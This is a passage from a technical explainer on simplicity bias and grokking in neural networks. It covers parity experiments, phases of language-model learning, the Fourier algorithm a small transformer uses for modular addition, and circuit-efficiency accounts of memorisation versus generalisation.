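| Random | ordinary | not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | with description length | about 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Compiled from a program | with description length | about 870 | 100% |

The compiled network did far better on the second loss, but training from random weights never came close to matching it. Shaw and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the optimisation. In a simpler test, they traced part of the problem to the way the method learns to encode the weights.

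### Parity with noise

*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compares small transformers with plain MLPs, which have no attention layers. The networks read d random bits and have to learn the parity of a hidden half of them. With 16 bits, the parity changes only when one of the eight relevant bits is flipped, so the sensitivity is 0.5, the same as for a table of random answers. But specifying which eight bits matter takes only about 14 bits, while the table takes 65,536.

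Both kinds of network learned the 16-bit rule from 8,000 training examples, about an eighth of all possible inputs, and generalised perfectly to unseen inputs. They could have memorised the examples instead, so their success suggests a bias towards structure that average sensitivity does not capture.

More data helped the MLPs but could make the transformers do worse. Paren trained the transformers on an 18-bit rule, first for 10,000 steps and then for a number of steps that grew with the dataset, so that they saw each example about 320 times.

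| Training examples | 10,000 steps: training / unseen accuracy | About 320 passes: training / unseen accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% / 53.7% | 81.7% / 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% / 75.7% | 86.7% / 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% / 54.9% | 79.2% / 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% / 50.1% | 100% / 100% |

With 2,400 examples and 10,000 steps, the transformers memorised the data. With 80,000 examples, they learned almost nothing in 10,000 steps, but learned the rule perfectly when they trained for longer. When every batch contained new examples, they failed to learn rules of 12 bits or more within 10,000 steps, although 8,000 repeated examples were enough to learn a 16-bit rule. Fresh data makes memorisation useless, but it can slow learning the rule. Paren suggests that more varied examples make the gradient noisier, but did not test this.

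Paren also gave some of the training examples wrong labels. The MLPs often fitted the wrong labels and failed on correctly labelled examples, while the transformers were more likely to learn the rule. Paren notes that Vasudeva and colleagues, and Peters and colleagues, had observed the same strong bias in transformers. Even when every label was correct, the transformers had more trouble than the MLPs with rules that depend on many bits.

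The comparison does not isolate attention as the cause. The transformers also had about 35 times as many weights as the MLPs, and only the transformers were trained with weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network), both of which discourage memorisation.

### Simple patterns first

Networks also tend to learn simpler functions earlier in training. According to Paren's summary, Nakkiran and colleagues showed in 2019 that a network at first behaves much like a linear model, which only adds up weighted inputs. The network keeps what it learned in that phase until the end of training, and adds more complex corrections to it.

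Language models go through a similar sequence of heuristics based on word statistics. The simplest is a word's overall frequency. An n-gram probability is the probability of a word given the n−1 words before it, so a 2-gram probability uses only the previous word, as in the "Barack Obama" example, and a 5-gram probability uses the previous four.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) followed this process in over 1,400 saved copies of language models from different points in training. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. Most were transformers, but some used the Mamba or RWKV architectures. The researchers recorded the probability that each copy gave to tens of thousands of words in sentences that did not occur in its training data. They then tried to predict those probabilities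 from each word's frequency, its 5-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words.

All the models went through the same phases:

1. Their predictions first moved towards word frequency. Similarity of meaning also began to matter, but the 5-gram probability did not yet help.
2. The influence of frequency then fell, and that of the 5-gram probability rose. A separate analysis showed the models matching 2-grams, 3-grams and longer sequences most closely in turn.
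3. Finally, the changes slowed down and the balance began to settle.

Models with different architectures trained on the same text in the same order made very similar predictions, with a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may shape these phases more than the architecture does.

Counting word combinations suggests why a model would learn simple statistics first. A model can match word frequencies by adjusting one number per word, and every word in the training data helps to set those numbers. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion possible pairs, most of which occur rarely or never, and longer sequences are rarer still.

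At the height of the frequency phase, the three numbers explained between 86% and 98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. The share then fell, most in the largest models, though it stayed above half. By then the largest models were already doing better than the small ones on standard benchmarks, so what they learned beyond the three heuristics was probably useful.

These percentages do not measure how much a model relies on heuristics internally. Word frequencies and n-grams describe real regularities in text, so a model that carried out the underlying computation would also give higher probabilities to common words and familiar phrases. The percentages also cover all kinds of words, so a computation that matters for only 1% of them would hardly change the result. However, the models gave common words more probability than the 5-grams alone would justify, which suggests that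 some of the early bias persists.

### When a simple feature crowds out the right one

A network that learns the simplest useful feature first may never learn a better one. Suppose two features predict the label in training, but only the harder one will still predict it afterwards. With cross-entropy loss, the size of the gradient on the right answer's logit is proportional to 1 − q, where q is the probability the network gives that answer. Once the simple feature has raised q from 0.5 to 0.99, this gradient is 50 times smaller, so little remains for learning the harder feature. Similarly, a network that could use the ruler in the photographs of skin lesions had little to gain from learning features of the lesion.

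As Paren summarises their 2020 work, Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. The simplest feature needs a single straight cut, while one whose classes alternate in bands needs several. They found that networks can rely on the simplest feature alone and ignore the others. This reliance made the networks more fragile when the data changed, and could hurt generalisation even when the simpler feature was less predictive. Training several networks and combining their answers did little to help.

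Paren tested a similar conflict between one perfect rule and five weak ones. Each weak rule was the parity of a few bits and agreed with the label 60% of the time. The perfect rule used up to 14 bits. With 8,000 examples, both transformers and MLPs reached about 99.9% accuracy in training, but they struggled to use the perfect rule once it involved ten or more bits, or 14 when the weak rules were simplest.

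If the weak rules make independent errors, the best way to combine them is a majority vote, which is right only 68% of the time. So networks that failed to use the perfect rule must have memorised many of the remaining answers. Such a network combines partial rules with stored exceptions, but this cannot be seen from its training accuracy.

Networks do not always favour the simpler feature. In another test, Paren paired an 8-bit rule that was right 85% of the time with a second rule of 6 to 12 bits. With at least 80,000 examples, both the MLPs and the transformers learned to use the better rule. When every batch contained fresh examples, the MLPs also got better at using the perfect rule among the five weak ones, but the transformers often got worse.

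### How far the bias depends on the architecture

The simplicity bias varies between networks, as the networks with σ = 8 showed. Mingard and colleagues could weaken it in networks with tanh neurons, but barely in networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative sums with zero. Paren cites work from 2024 in which Teney and colleagues traced the bias to particular components, including the function that each neuron applies. In 2025, the same group designed neurons that made networks favour complex functions instead.

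In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for biases that suit particular tasks. They replaced two fixed functions in a transformer, one in its neurons and one in its attention layers, with flexible curves. For each task, they first adjusted the curves on data they held back from ordinary training. They then fixed the curves and trained new transformers from scratch, so any advantage had to come from the architecture rather than from previously learned weights.

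The new transformers learned four-digit addition and nested arithmetic with remainders two to three times as fast as ordinary transformers. Ordinary transformers fitted the training data for nested arithmetic perfectly but made mistakes on new examples, a problem the new design solved. The new transformers' results also varied less between runs.

These gains rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks. A design for addition helped with addition in reversed digit order, but many designs did worse than an ordinary transformer on tasks they were not made for. On English text and code, the gains were smaller but carried over much better. Teney and colleagues conclude that the ordinary transformer suits natural language better than code, and suits algorithmic tasks poorly.

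How simple a function is for a network depends partly on the operations the network has to build it from. Addition is simple by description length, yet changing the activation function in a transformer's neurons can greatly alter how easily it learns to add. This complicates any general claim that networks favour simple functions.

### Choosing the simpler hypothesis in context

A language model can also pick up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If the examples fit both a simple pattern and a complex one, the model's predictions must follow one of them or a mixture of the two.

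*In-Context Occam's Razor* (Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues, 2025) studied this choice by training transformers on an equal mix of two kinds of random sequence. In an order-1 Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the previous one, and in an order-3 chain, on the previous three. Any order-1 chain is also an order-3 chain in which the two older symbols make no difference. When given a new order-1 sequence, the transformers made predictions that matched the frequencies of pairs of symbols in it. On order-3 sequences, they used the frequencies of four-symbol runs instead.

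An ideal predictor would do the same, for a reason that comes from probability theory. With V different symbols, an order-s chain has V^s × (V − 1) probabilities to fill in. The probability of a sequence of length T under that order, averaged over all possible chains, is approximately

ln p(sequence | order s) ≈ fit − ½ V^s (V − 1) ln T,

where "fit" is the log-probability of the sequence under the best chain of that order. With three symbols and a sequence of 300, the penalty is about 17 nats for order 1 and 154 for order 3. The order-3 explanation therefore has to fit better by 137 nats, or about 0.46 per symbol, before it becomes the more probable one. On a true order-1 sequence, it has no such advantage.

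This can happen without any built-in bias towards simplicity in the architecture, because the best possible next-token predictor weighs each kind of chain by its probability given the sequence so far, and training on the mix pushes the transformer towards that predictor.

The same reasoning implies that the preference should depend on the training data, and it did. Transformers trained only on order-3 chains kept using runs of four when given an order-1 sequence, instead of switching to pairs, because nothing in their training had favoured the simpler explanation. Deora and colleagues found the same in linear regression, where the simple cases used only half of the input variables.

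Transformers learned to handle order-1 sequences even when these made up only a tenth of the training mix. As the order-1 share grew, they took longer to learn the order-3 rule and increasingly treated order-3 sequences as order 1. Larger batches, which contain more order-3 examples per step, partly offset this. When a transformer trained on orders 1 and 3 received an order-2 sequence, it did not clearly settle on any one rule.

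Finally, Deora and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, short lists of bit strings whose labels fitted two rules, "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits". When the rules disagreed on a new string, GPT-4 mostly followed the first bit. When only the majority rule fitted the examples, its answers agreed more with that rule. Copying the first bit is simpler by both measures. It has a shorter description and, for five-bit strings, a sensitivity of 0.2, compared with 0.3 for the majority rule. But the first bit is also the easiest to pick out, and the preference may have come from GPT-4's training data, which the researchers could not vary.

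## The circuit a small transformer learns for modular addition

How simple modular addition is depends on whether you measure it by description length or sensitivity, so it was hard to guess what a transformer would learn for it. Nanda and colleagues worked this out for their one-layer transformer, described earlier, which adds modulo 113. They found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles, and they named this algorithm Fourier multiplication. It works much like turning the hand of a clock, and Zhong and colleagues later called it the "clock" algorithm.

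On a clock with 113 hours, you can add 80 and 60 by turning the hand 80 steps from the top and then another 60. The hand passes the top once and stops at 27. You don't have to subtract 113, because a full turn leaves the hand where it started.

### The algorithm

A wave of frequency k gives each number n the angle wn, where w = 2πk/p. As n goes from 0 to p, the angle makes k full turns. The network uses several frequencies, and does the following for each:

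1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these through the angle-addition identities:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute a score:
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

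The logit of c is the sum of its scores over all the frequencies, some of which may count more than others.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. If p is prime, as 113 is, this happens only when c is the right answer.

Most of this is easy for a transformer. The embedding can store the sine and cosine of every number, and the output weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc), which are fixed numbers. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which a weighted sum cannot do.

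### A worked example

If p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the total is 8, so the right answer is 8 mod 7 = 1. With k = 1, each unit is a turn of 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 154.3° | −0.901 | 0.434 |
| 5 | 257.1° | −0.223 | −0.975 |

The identities in step 2 give

cos(w(a + b)) = (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) ≈ 0.623
sin(w(a + b)) = (0.434)(−0.223) + (−0.901)(−0.975) ≈ 0.782

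These are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the angle of the number 1. Step 3 therefore gives 0.623 × 0.623 + 0.782 × 0.782 ≈ 1.00 for c = 1. For c = 2, whose cosine and sine are −0.223 and 0.975, it gives about 0.62.

The same calculation with k = 2 and k = 3 fills in the rest of this table:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
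| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best candidates. But a wrong candidate that scores high at one frequency scores low at the others, so adding the scores from all three frequencies widens the gap to 3.5. For p = 7 there are only three distinct frequencies, since k = 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as k = 3, 2 and 1.

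### Why 113 needs several frequencies

For p = 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answers. The right answer scores 1 and those wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, a gap of 0.0015. Choosing another frequency changes which wrong answers score highest, but not the gap. With k = 14, they are the numbers 8 away from the right answer, because 8 × 14 = 112, which is one short of 113.

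With one frequency, the right answer would still have the highest logit, but training rewards high probability. An answer whose logit is higher than another's by g is e^g times as likely, so a network needs a lead of about 4.6 to make the right answer 100 times as likely as the next most likely answer. With one frequency, it would have to multiply its scores by about 3,000 to get that lead. This would take large weights, which weight decay discourages, and would magnify any small errors in the scores.

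Nanda and colleagues show how a few more frequencies solve the problem. Numbers 8 away from the right answer score almost 1 at frequency 14, but −0.99 at frequency 35. Numbers 16 away score above 0.96 at both, so the network needs another frequency where they score low, such as 52. Their network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59. Doubling the scores is enough to make the right answer 100 times as likely as any wrong one.

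### Waves in the weights and activations

Nanda and colleagues found these frequencies with the Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a pattern contains. There are 56 distinct frequencies for p = 113. A lookup table with no structure would probably contain some of each, but the network's embeddings contained significant amounts of only six. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of these six, the key frequencies.

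The activity of the attention heads and neurons also rose and fell periodically as the inputs changed. This suggests that the network works with angles, but does not show how it combines them.

The weights from the neurons to the logits form a table with 113 rows and 512 columns. A table of that shape could respond to as many as 113 independent patterns of neuron activity, but this one had an approximate rank of 10, meaning that it responded almost entirely to ten patterns. These corresponded to a cosine and a sine for each key frequency. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the table's overall magnitude.

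If the network uses this algorithm, the neurons' output along each of these directions should be a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)). Nanda and colleagues found that this single term accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation. For frequency 14, for example, the cosine direction contained 44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), which is very close to a multiple of cos(w(a + b)) by the identity in step 2. A weighted sum of the five scores cos(w(a + b − c)) accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

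Most neurons were tuned to a single frequency. For 433 of the 512, sines and cosines of one key frequency, and products of two of them, explained over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity. The output weights of these neurons had the same frequency. For example, the 44 neurons tuned to frequency 14 affected the logits almost entirely through waves of frequency 14.

Attention does some of the multiplication. At the equals sign, each head divides its attention between a and b. In two of the four heads, the share that goes to a varies as a wave, and the head multiplies this share by the information it copies, which is mostly waves of the same frequency. This produces terms such as cos(wa) cos(wb), for frequency 35 in one head and 52 in the other. The other two heads have opposite attention patterns that cancel, so together they only make the embeddings larger. The neurons must therefore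 produce most of the products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42.

### What the ablations establish

The fits show that the algorithm describes the network well. Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depends on the parts the fits identify by removing or replacing them and measuring the loss. Guessing uniformly among 113 answers gives a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
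|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies in each neuron | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 0.00000012 |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |
| Remove all frequencies except the key ones from the logits | 0.00000007 |

Replacing the neurons' activity with the formulas raised the loss by only 3% and did not affect accuracy. The formulas therefore capture nearly everything about these neurons that matters for the answers, but they do not explain how a neuron that only takes a weighted sum and sets negative values to zero comes to follow one. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) criticises this gap because it left the MLP layer a black box whose inputs and outputs were known.

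Removing the ten directions made the network worse than guessing. This follows almost entirely from the rank of the output weights. They respond to hardly anything outside those directions, so removing the directions would ruin the answers whatever the neurons were computing. The test confirms that the network has no other important route from its neurons to its answers. The evidence that the directions carry cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) comes from the fits and from the test that kept only those waves in each neuron.

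Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing all the other frequencies at once lowered the loss by 70%. The key frequencies are therefore sufficient for the right answers, and what the network adds at other frequencies is slightly harmful noise. The improvement is tiny in absolute terms because the network already gave the right answer a probability of more than 99.9999%.

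However, these tests change the logits after the network has computed them, so they cannot show how it computed them. Another circuit could produce similar waves through a different computation, and Zhong and colleagues later found one that does. Nanda and colleagues also applied versions of the logit tests throughout training to follow the network's shift from memorising to generalising.

### Other runs

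Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks, changing only the random starting weights, and found the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies that differed between runs. As before, removing the key frequencies made the networks worse than guessing, and removing all the others lowered the loss. The team found variants of the algorithm in every network that generalised after training with weight decay, including networks with two layers and networks trained modulo 53 and 109.

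The sum of cosines fit some of these networks less well, explaining only 64% of the variation in the logits of one trained on 80% of the pairs. Networks trained with dropout instead of weight decay had five to nine key frequencies, and their embeddings were much less concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that such networks need redundancy because they cannot rely on any one neuron.

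### Gromov's weights

*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gives explicit weights that solve modular addition. The network is simpler than a transformer. It has no attention, and each neuron squares the sum it receives, which produces a product because (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy.

Each neuron has one frequency and three phases, φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, which shift its waves sideways. Its weight is cos(wa + φ₁) for the first input, cos(wb + φ₂) for the second, and cos(wc + φ₃) for the candidate answer c. When the neuron squares the sum of its two input weights, the product term is

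2 cos(wa + φ₁) cos(wb + φ₂) = cos(w(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂) + cos(w(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂)

The output weight multiplies all of this by cos(wc + φ₃). Among the results is

½ cos(w(a + b − c) + φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃)

If φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂, the phases cancel and leave half of cos(w(a + b − c)), the same score as in the transformer. The other terms keep phases that depend on φ₁ and φ₂. If φ₁ and φ₂ vary randomly from neuron to neuron, these unwanted terms mostly cancel. With N neurons, the sum of the useful terms grows in proportion to N, while the sum of the unwanted ones grows only as about the square root of N, so the weights work better as the network gets wider.

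Gromov then trained such networks on addition modulo 97 and compared them with his solution. The trained weights were also close to waves, and φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered strongly around zero. Trained networks reached perfect accuracy with fewer neurons than his formula needs, because training can adjust the phases so that they cancel better than random phases do.

Yip and colleagues consider this insufficient evidence that the trained networks use Gromov's algorithm, since a network might have weights close to single waves and still compute something else. The clustered phases do support Gromov's account, because his formula requires that relation between the phases, while weights could be periodic without it. But he did not test the trained networks with ablations like those Nanda and colleagues had used on their transformer.

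Gromov also could not prove that the weights work for neurons that replace negative sums with zero, though his experiments show they do if the network is wide enough. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer network of this kind with 512 neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 23. Every neuron settled on one frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. This matches Gromov's condition, because the network treats both inputs alike and φ₁ and φ₂ are therefore equal. Within each frequency, the phases spread almost evenly around the circle, so the neurons' errors cancelled out.

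*Assign and Add* (2026), a study of compositional arithmetic, reports that the input to one neuron in a transformer also matched Gromov's formula almost perfectly for every pair of numbers.

None of this explains why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain this using the statistics of the training data. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained by itself does not always settle on a single frequency.

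### Recurrent networks and image generators

In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network to add modulo 113, using 30% of the possible pairs. The network has no attention, so it has to carry the first number forward in its internal state. It still learned to represent cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), using six frequencies, and its output weights had twelve significant directions, again two per frequency.

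Removing a single frequency left this network's accuracy above 99%. When Rangamani removed more, accuracy fell to 87% with three gone, 28% with four, 6% with five and 0.9% with all six, which is chance. This is consistent with the finding that the transformer needs each of its key frequencies, because Nanda and colleagues measured loss in that test, not accuracy. Losing one frequency narrows the right answer's lead, which raises the loss, but the right answer can still have the highest logit.

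The transformer uses only six of the 56 available frequencies. Gromov's solution uses every frequency, as do the networks in most theoretical work, according to Rangamani. Rangamani leaves open what in training makes recurrent networks and transformers use so few.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found similar waves in a model that generates images by gradually removing noise. The model received pictures of two letters from A to W, which stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and had to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. When each letter always had the same picture, the model grokked the task and used four frequencies. The expected sums of products, as in step 2, explained 87% to 96% of the variation along the directions that the researchers linked to the answer.

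The original design failed to grok when each letter had 256 different pictures. Kim and colleagues then added a layer before attention that grouped different pictures of the same letter together, and the model grokked, reaching 94% accuracy on unseen pairs. They also gave the model a noisy picture of a wrong answer at different points in the drawing process. Early on, the model could still correct the picture to the right letter. Later, it only removed the noise from the wrong letter, and the concentration on a few frequencies had largely disappeared.

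## How training moves from memorising to generalising

For most of the delay in grokking, accuracy on unseen examples barely changes, so the accuracy curve cannot show whether the network is making progress. Nanda and colleagues looked for hidden progress in their modular addition network. Once they knew the finished network's five key frequencies, they could check how much each earlier version relied on them.

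### Restricted and excluded loss

They used two measures, both of which remove waves from the logits:

- Restricted loss is the loss when you keep only the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, plus a constant. It falls as the general circuit becomes able to produce good answers by itself.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when you remove the key frequencies and keep everything else. A stored table should be spread over all the frequencies, so losing five of the 56 should hardly affect it. Excluded loss therefore stays low while the network relies on memorisation, and rises as it comes to rely on the general circuit.

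In the main run, these measures divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training data, which in this run took one training step.

| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

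During circuit formation, the ordinary training loss stays flat while the excluded loss on the same examples rises. The network still answers correctly, but it relies increasingly on the key frequencies. The general circuit therefore forms well before accuracy on unseen pairs jumps. That jump comes during cleanup, when the network loses its memorised answers.

Leftover memorisation can hide a working general circuit. Suppose that, on an unseen pair, the general circuit raises the right answer's logit by 5 and the memorising circuit raises a wrong answer's logit by 8. The network answers wrongly. If the memorising circuit's contribution shrinks to 4, the network answers correctly, although the general circuit has not changed. On training pairs, both circuits raise the correct answer's logit, so training accuracy stays at 100%.

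The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup, which suggests that weight decay drives both phases. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network without weight decay, its excluded loss did not rise, so the general circuit apparently never formed.

The network still generalised when dropout replaced weight decay, but not when an L1 penalty did. An L1 penalty adds the total absolute size of the weights to the loss, which pushes many of them to zero. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the penalty failed because it concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm needs many. A network with fewer active weights is simpler in one sense, so not every pressure towards simplicity helps with generalisation.

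The four runs with other starting weights went through the same phases. All finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup came at different times. The two measures cannot predict those times, because computing them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that avoids this problem by trying all 56 frequencies and taking the highest excluded loss, but it works only for modular addition.

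### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

A network that answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more confident. This usually takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the result of these opposing pressures depends on each circuit's efficiency, meaning how large its logits are for a given weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights).

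Suppose that a circuit needs a norm of P to produce logits of size 1. In a simple network with κ layers, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ, so logits of size s need a norm of s^(1/κ) × P. If the general and memorising circuits give the same answers on the training examples, the prediction loss depends only on the total s_gen + s_mem. For any given total, weight decay favours the split with the smallest value of

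s_gen^(2/κ) P_gen² + s_mem^(2/κ) P_mem²

If κ is 2 or more, this value is smallest when the more efficient circuit produces all of the logits. If κ is less than 2, both circuits remain active, and the size of each circuit's logits is proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

Varma and colleagues ran a simulation with κ = 1.2, P_gen = 1 and P_mem = 2. These values make the exponent −3, so the general circuit's logits are eight times as large as the memorising circuit's at the minimum. Each "circuit" was a fixed table of answers, and gradient descent adjusted only its strength. They set the general table to grow more slowly at first. The simulation reproduced grokking, with the memorising table dominating early and the general table gradually replacing it.

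When the general table was less efficient than the memorising one, the test loss never fell. When both tables could grow equally fast, the test loss fell together with the training loss. So grokking can arise when a general circuit exists, is more efficient than memorising and takes longer to learn. The simulation had all three conditions built in, so it is not evidence that real networks meet them. In the modular addition network, the restricted and excluded losses are evidence that a general circuit exists and develops slowly.

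Varma and colleagues do not explain why the general circuit takes longer to learn. Nanda and colleagues speculate that the steps of an algorithm are useful only in combination. In modular addition, for example, waves in the embedding help little until later layers multiply them and the output weights turn the products into scores. A memorised answer, by contrast, lowers the loss straight away. The first node in the path-star task was hard to learn for a similar reason.

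### The critical dataset size

A general circuit can handle a new training example without changing, so its cost in weights does not depend on the number of examples, D. A memorising circuit has to change for almost every new example. In the simplest case, its squared norm grows in proportion to D. For logits of a fixed size, the costs are then

general circuit: G
memorising circuit: m × D

where G and m are constants. The costs are equal at the critical dataset size, D_crit = G/m. With fewer examples, memorising is cheaper. With more, the general circuit is. The argument doesn't require exact proportionality, only that memorising starts out cheaper and becomes more expensive as the data grow.

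Stronger weight decay multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so D_crit stays the same. The theory therefore predicts that the strength of weight decay affects how quickly a network generalises, but not how much data it needs.

Varma and colleagues measured the weight norm that memorising and generalising networks each need. They trained some networks on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and others on large sets of correct sums. In the second group, they checked that over 95% of the size of the logits came from the expected waves. To produce logits of the same size, the memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the generalising networks did not. The results varied widely with the random starting weights, and a few memorising networks needed a smaller norm than generalising ones.

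The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalise, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs modulo 113, and then continued training them on between 390 and 1,494 of those pairs. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other pairs fell from 100% to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. With about 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks ended at around 70%. As predicted, changing the strength of weight decay had little effect on the number of pairs below which accuracy fell. Many other tasks in modular arithmetic and permutations gave similar results.

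Networks often lose old abilities when they train on new data. Here, the training data included no new examples, and every example was a correct sum.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mix of both and generalise only partly. The theory allows this outcome, called semi-grokking, but does not require it. To look for it, Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from random weights, each on between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs, or 12% to 16% of the table. At least six clearly ended up with middling accuracy, including one at 83%. Many others stayed partly accurate for a long time before generalising fully. One network with 1,532 pairs reached about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100%.

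The threshold depends on a network's history as well as the data. A network trained from random weights needed about 2,000 pairs to reach 70% accuracy, while one that had already generalised needed roughly half as many to stay at that level. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

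It also depends on the task. Nanda and colleagues varied both the modulus and the share of pairs in training:

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10% or 20% | no generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% to 50% | grokking |
| 113 | 60% or more | generalisation without a delay |
| 401 | 5% or 10% | memorisation only |
| 401 | 20% or 30% | generalisation without a delay |

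For modulus 401, 10% of the table is about 16,000 pairs, more than the entire table for 113, and it still was not enough.

With modulus 53 and 30% of the pairs, networks never generalised under the usual weight decay, but grokked when it was five times as strong. This could still fit the prediction that weight decay does not affect how much data a network needs, because the networks with weaker decay may only have needed more time. The network with 1,532 pairs took about 18 million epochs to generalise fully, whereas Nanda and colleagues' main run lasted 40,000.

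### What this means for simplicity bias

A preference for functions with short descriptions does not by itself explain these results. Modular addition takes one line of code, however many pairs are in the training set. With 30% of the pairs, a table of the training answers takes about 26,000 bits, yet the network memorised first. In the ungrokking experiment, even the table for the smallest subset takes about 2,700 bits, still far more than one line of code, yet networks that could already add went back to memorising.

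Weight norm explains these results better. The Fourier circuit works only if the weights in its embeddings, neurons and outputs are large enough, and a network with few training examples can memorise them with a smaller weight norm. In these experiments, networks generalised when they had enough data and some form of regularisation, meaning any pressure that limits how they fit the data. If they had a simplicity bias from the start, it did not make them generalise immediately.

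### Other explanations of the delay

The *Omnigrok* paper by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attributes the delay in generalising to large initial weights. As Varma and colleagues summarise it, a network with very large weights memorises quickly, but can generalise only after regularisation has reduced its weight norm to a "Goldilocks zone". If regularisation shrinks the weights by the usual 0.1% per step, weights that start ten times too large need about 2,300 steps to get there. Varma and colleagues accept that large weights can cause the delay on tasks such as image classification, but expect it to have a different cause in modular arithmetic.

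Two 2023 papers, by Kumar and colleagues and by Lyu and colleagues, attribute grokking to a change in how the network learns. Early in training, the weights may change so little that the network's features barely differ from their random starting state, and training only adjusts how much each feature counts. Researchers call this lazy training, or the kernel regime. In rich training, the features themselves change. According to this account, a network first memorises with its initial features and generalises only after it has learned better ones.

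Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, explain why lazy training fails on modular addition. To a network with random weights, the numbers are just symbols, so shuffling their names would make the task no easier or harder. Features fixed before training would therefore have to suit every shuffled version of the addition table. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that such features fail unless the network sees at least a constant share of all possible examples, however large the modulus p is. Networks that learn features and keep their weights small need no more than a share that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/p^(1/3), which halves when p is eight times as large.

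They also tracked this change in networks with one hidden layer. Their measure of feature change barely moved until the networks had fitted the training data, then moved drastically. They could reduce or even remove the gap between the training and test curves by changing the scale of the initial weights. This supports the lazy-training account, but *Omnigrok* predicts the same effect, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

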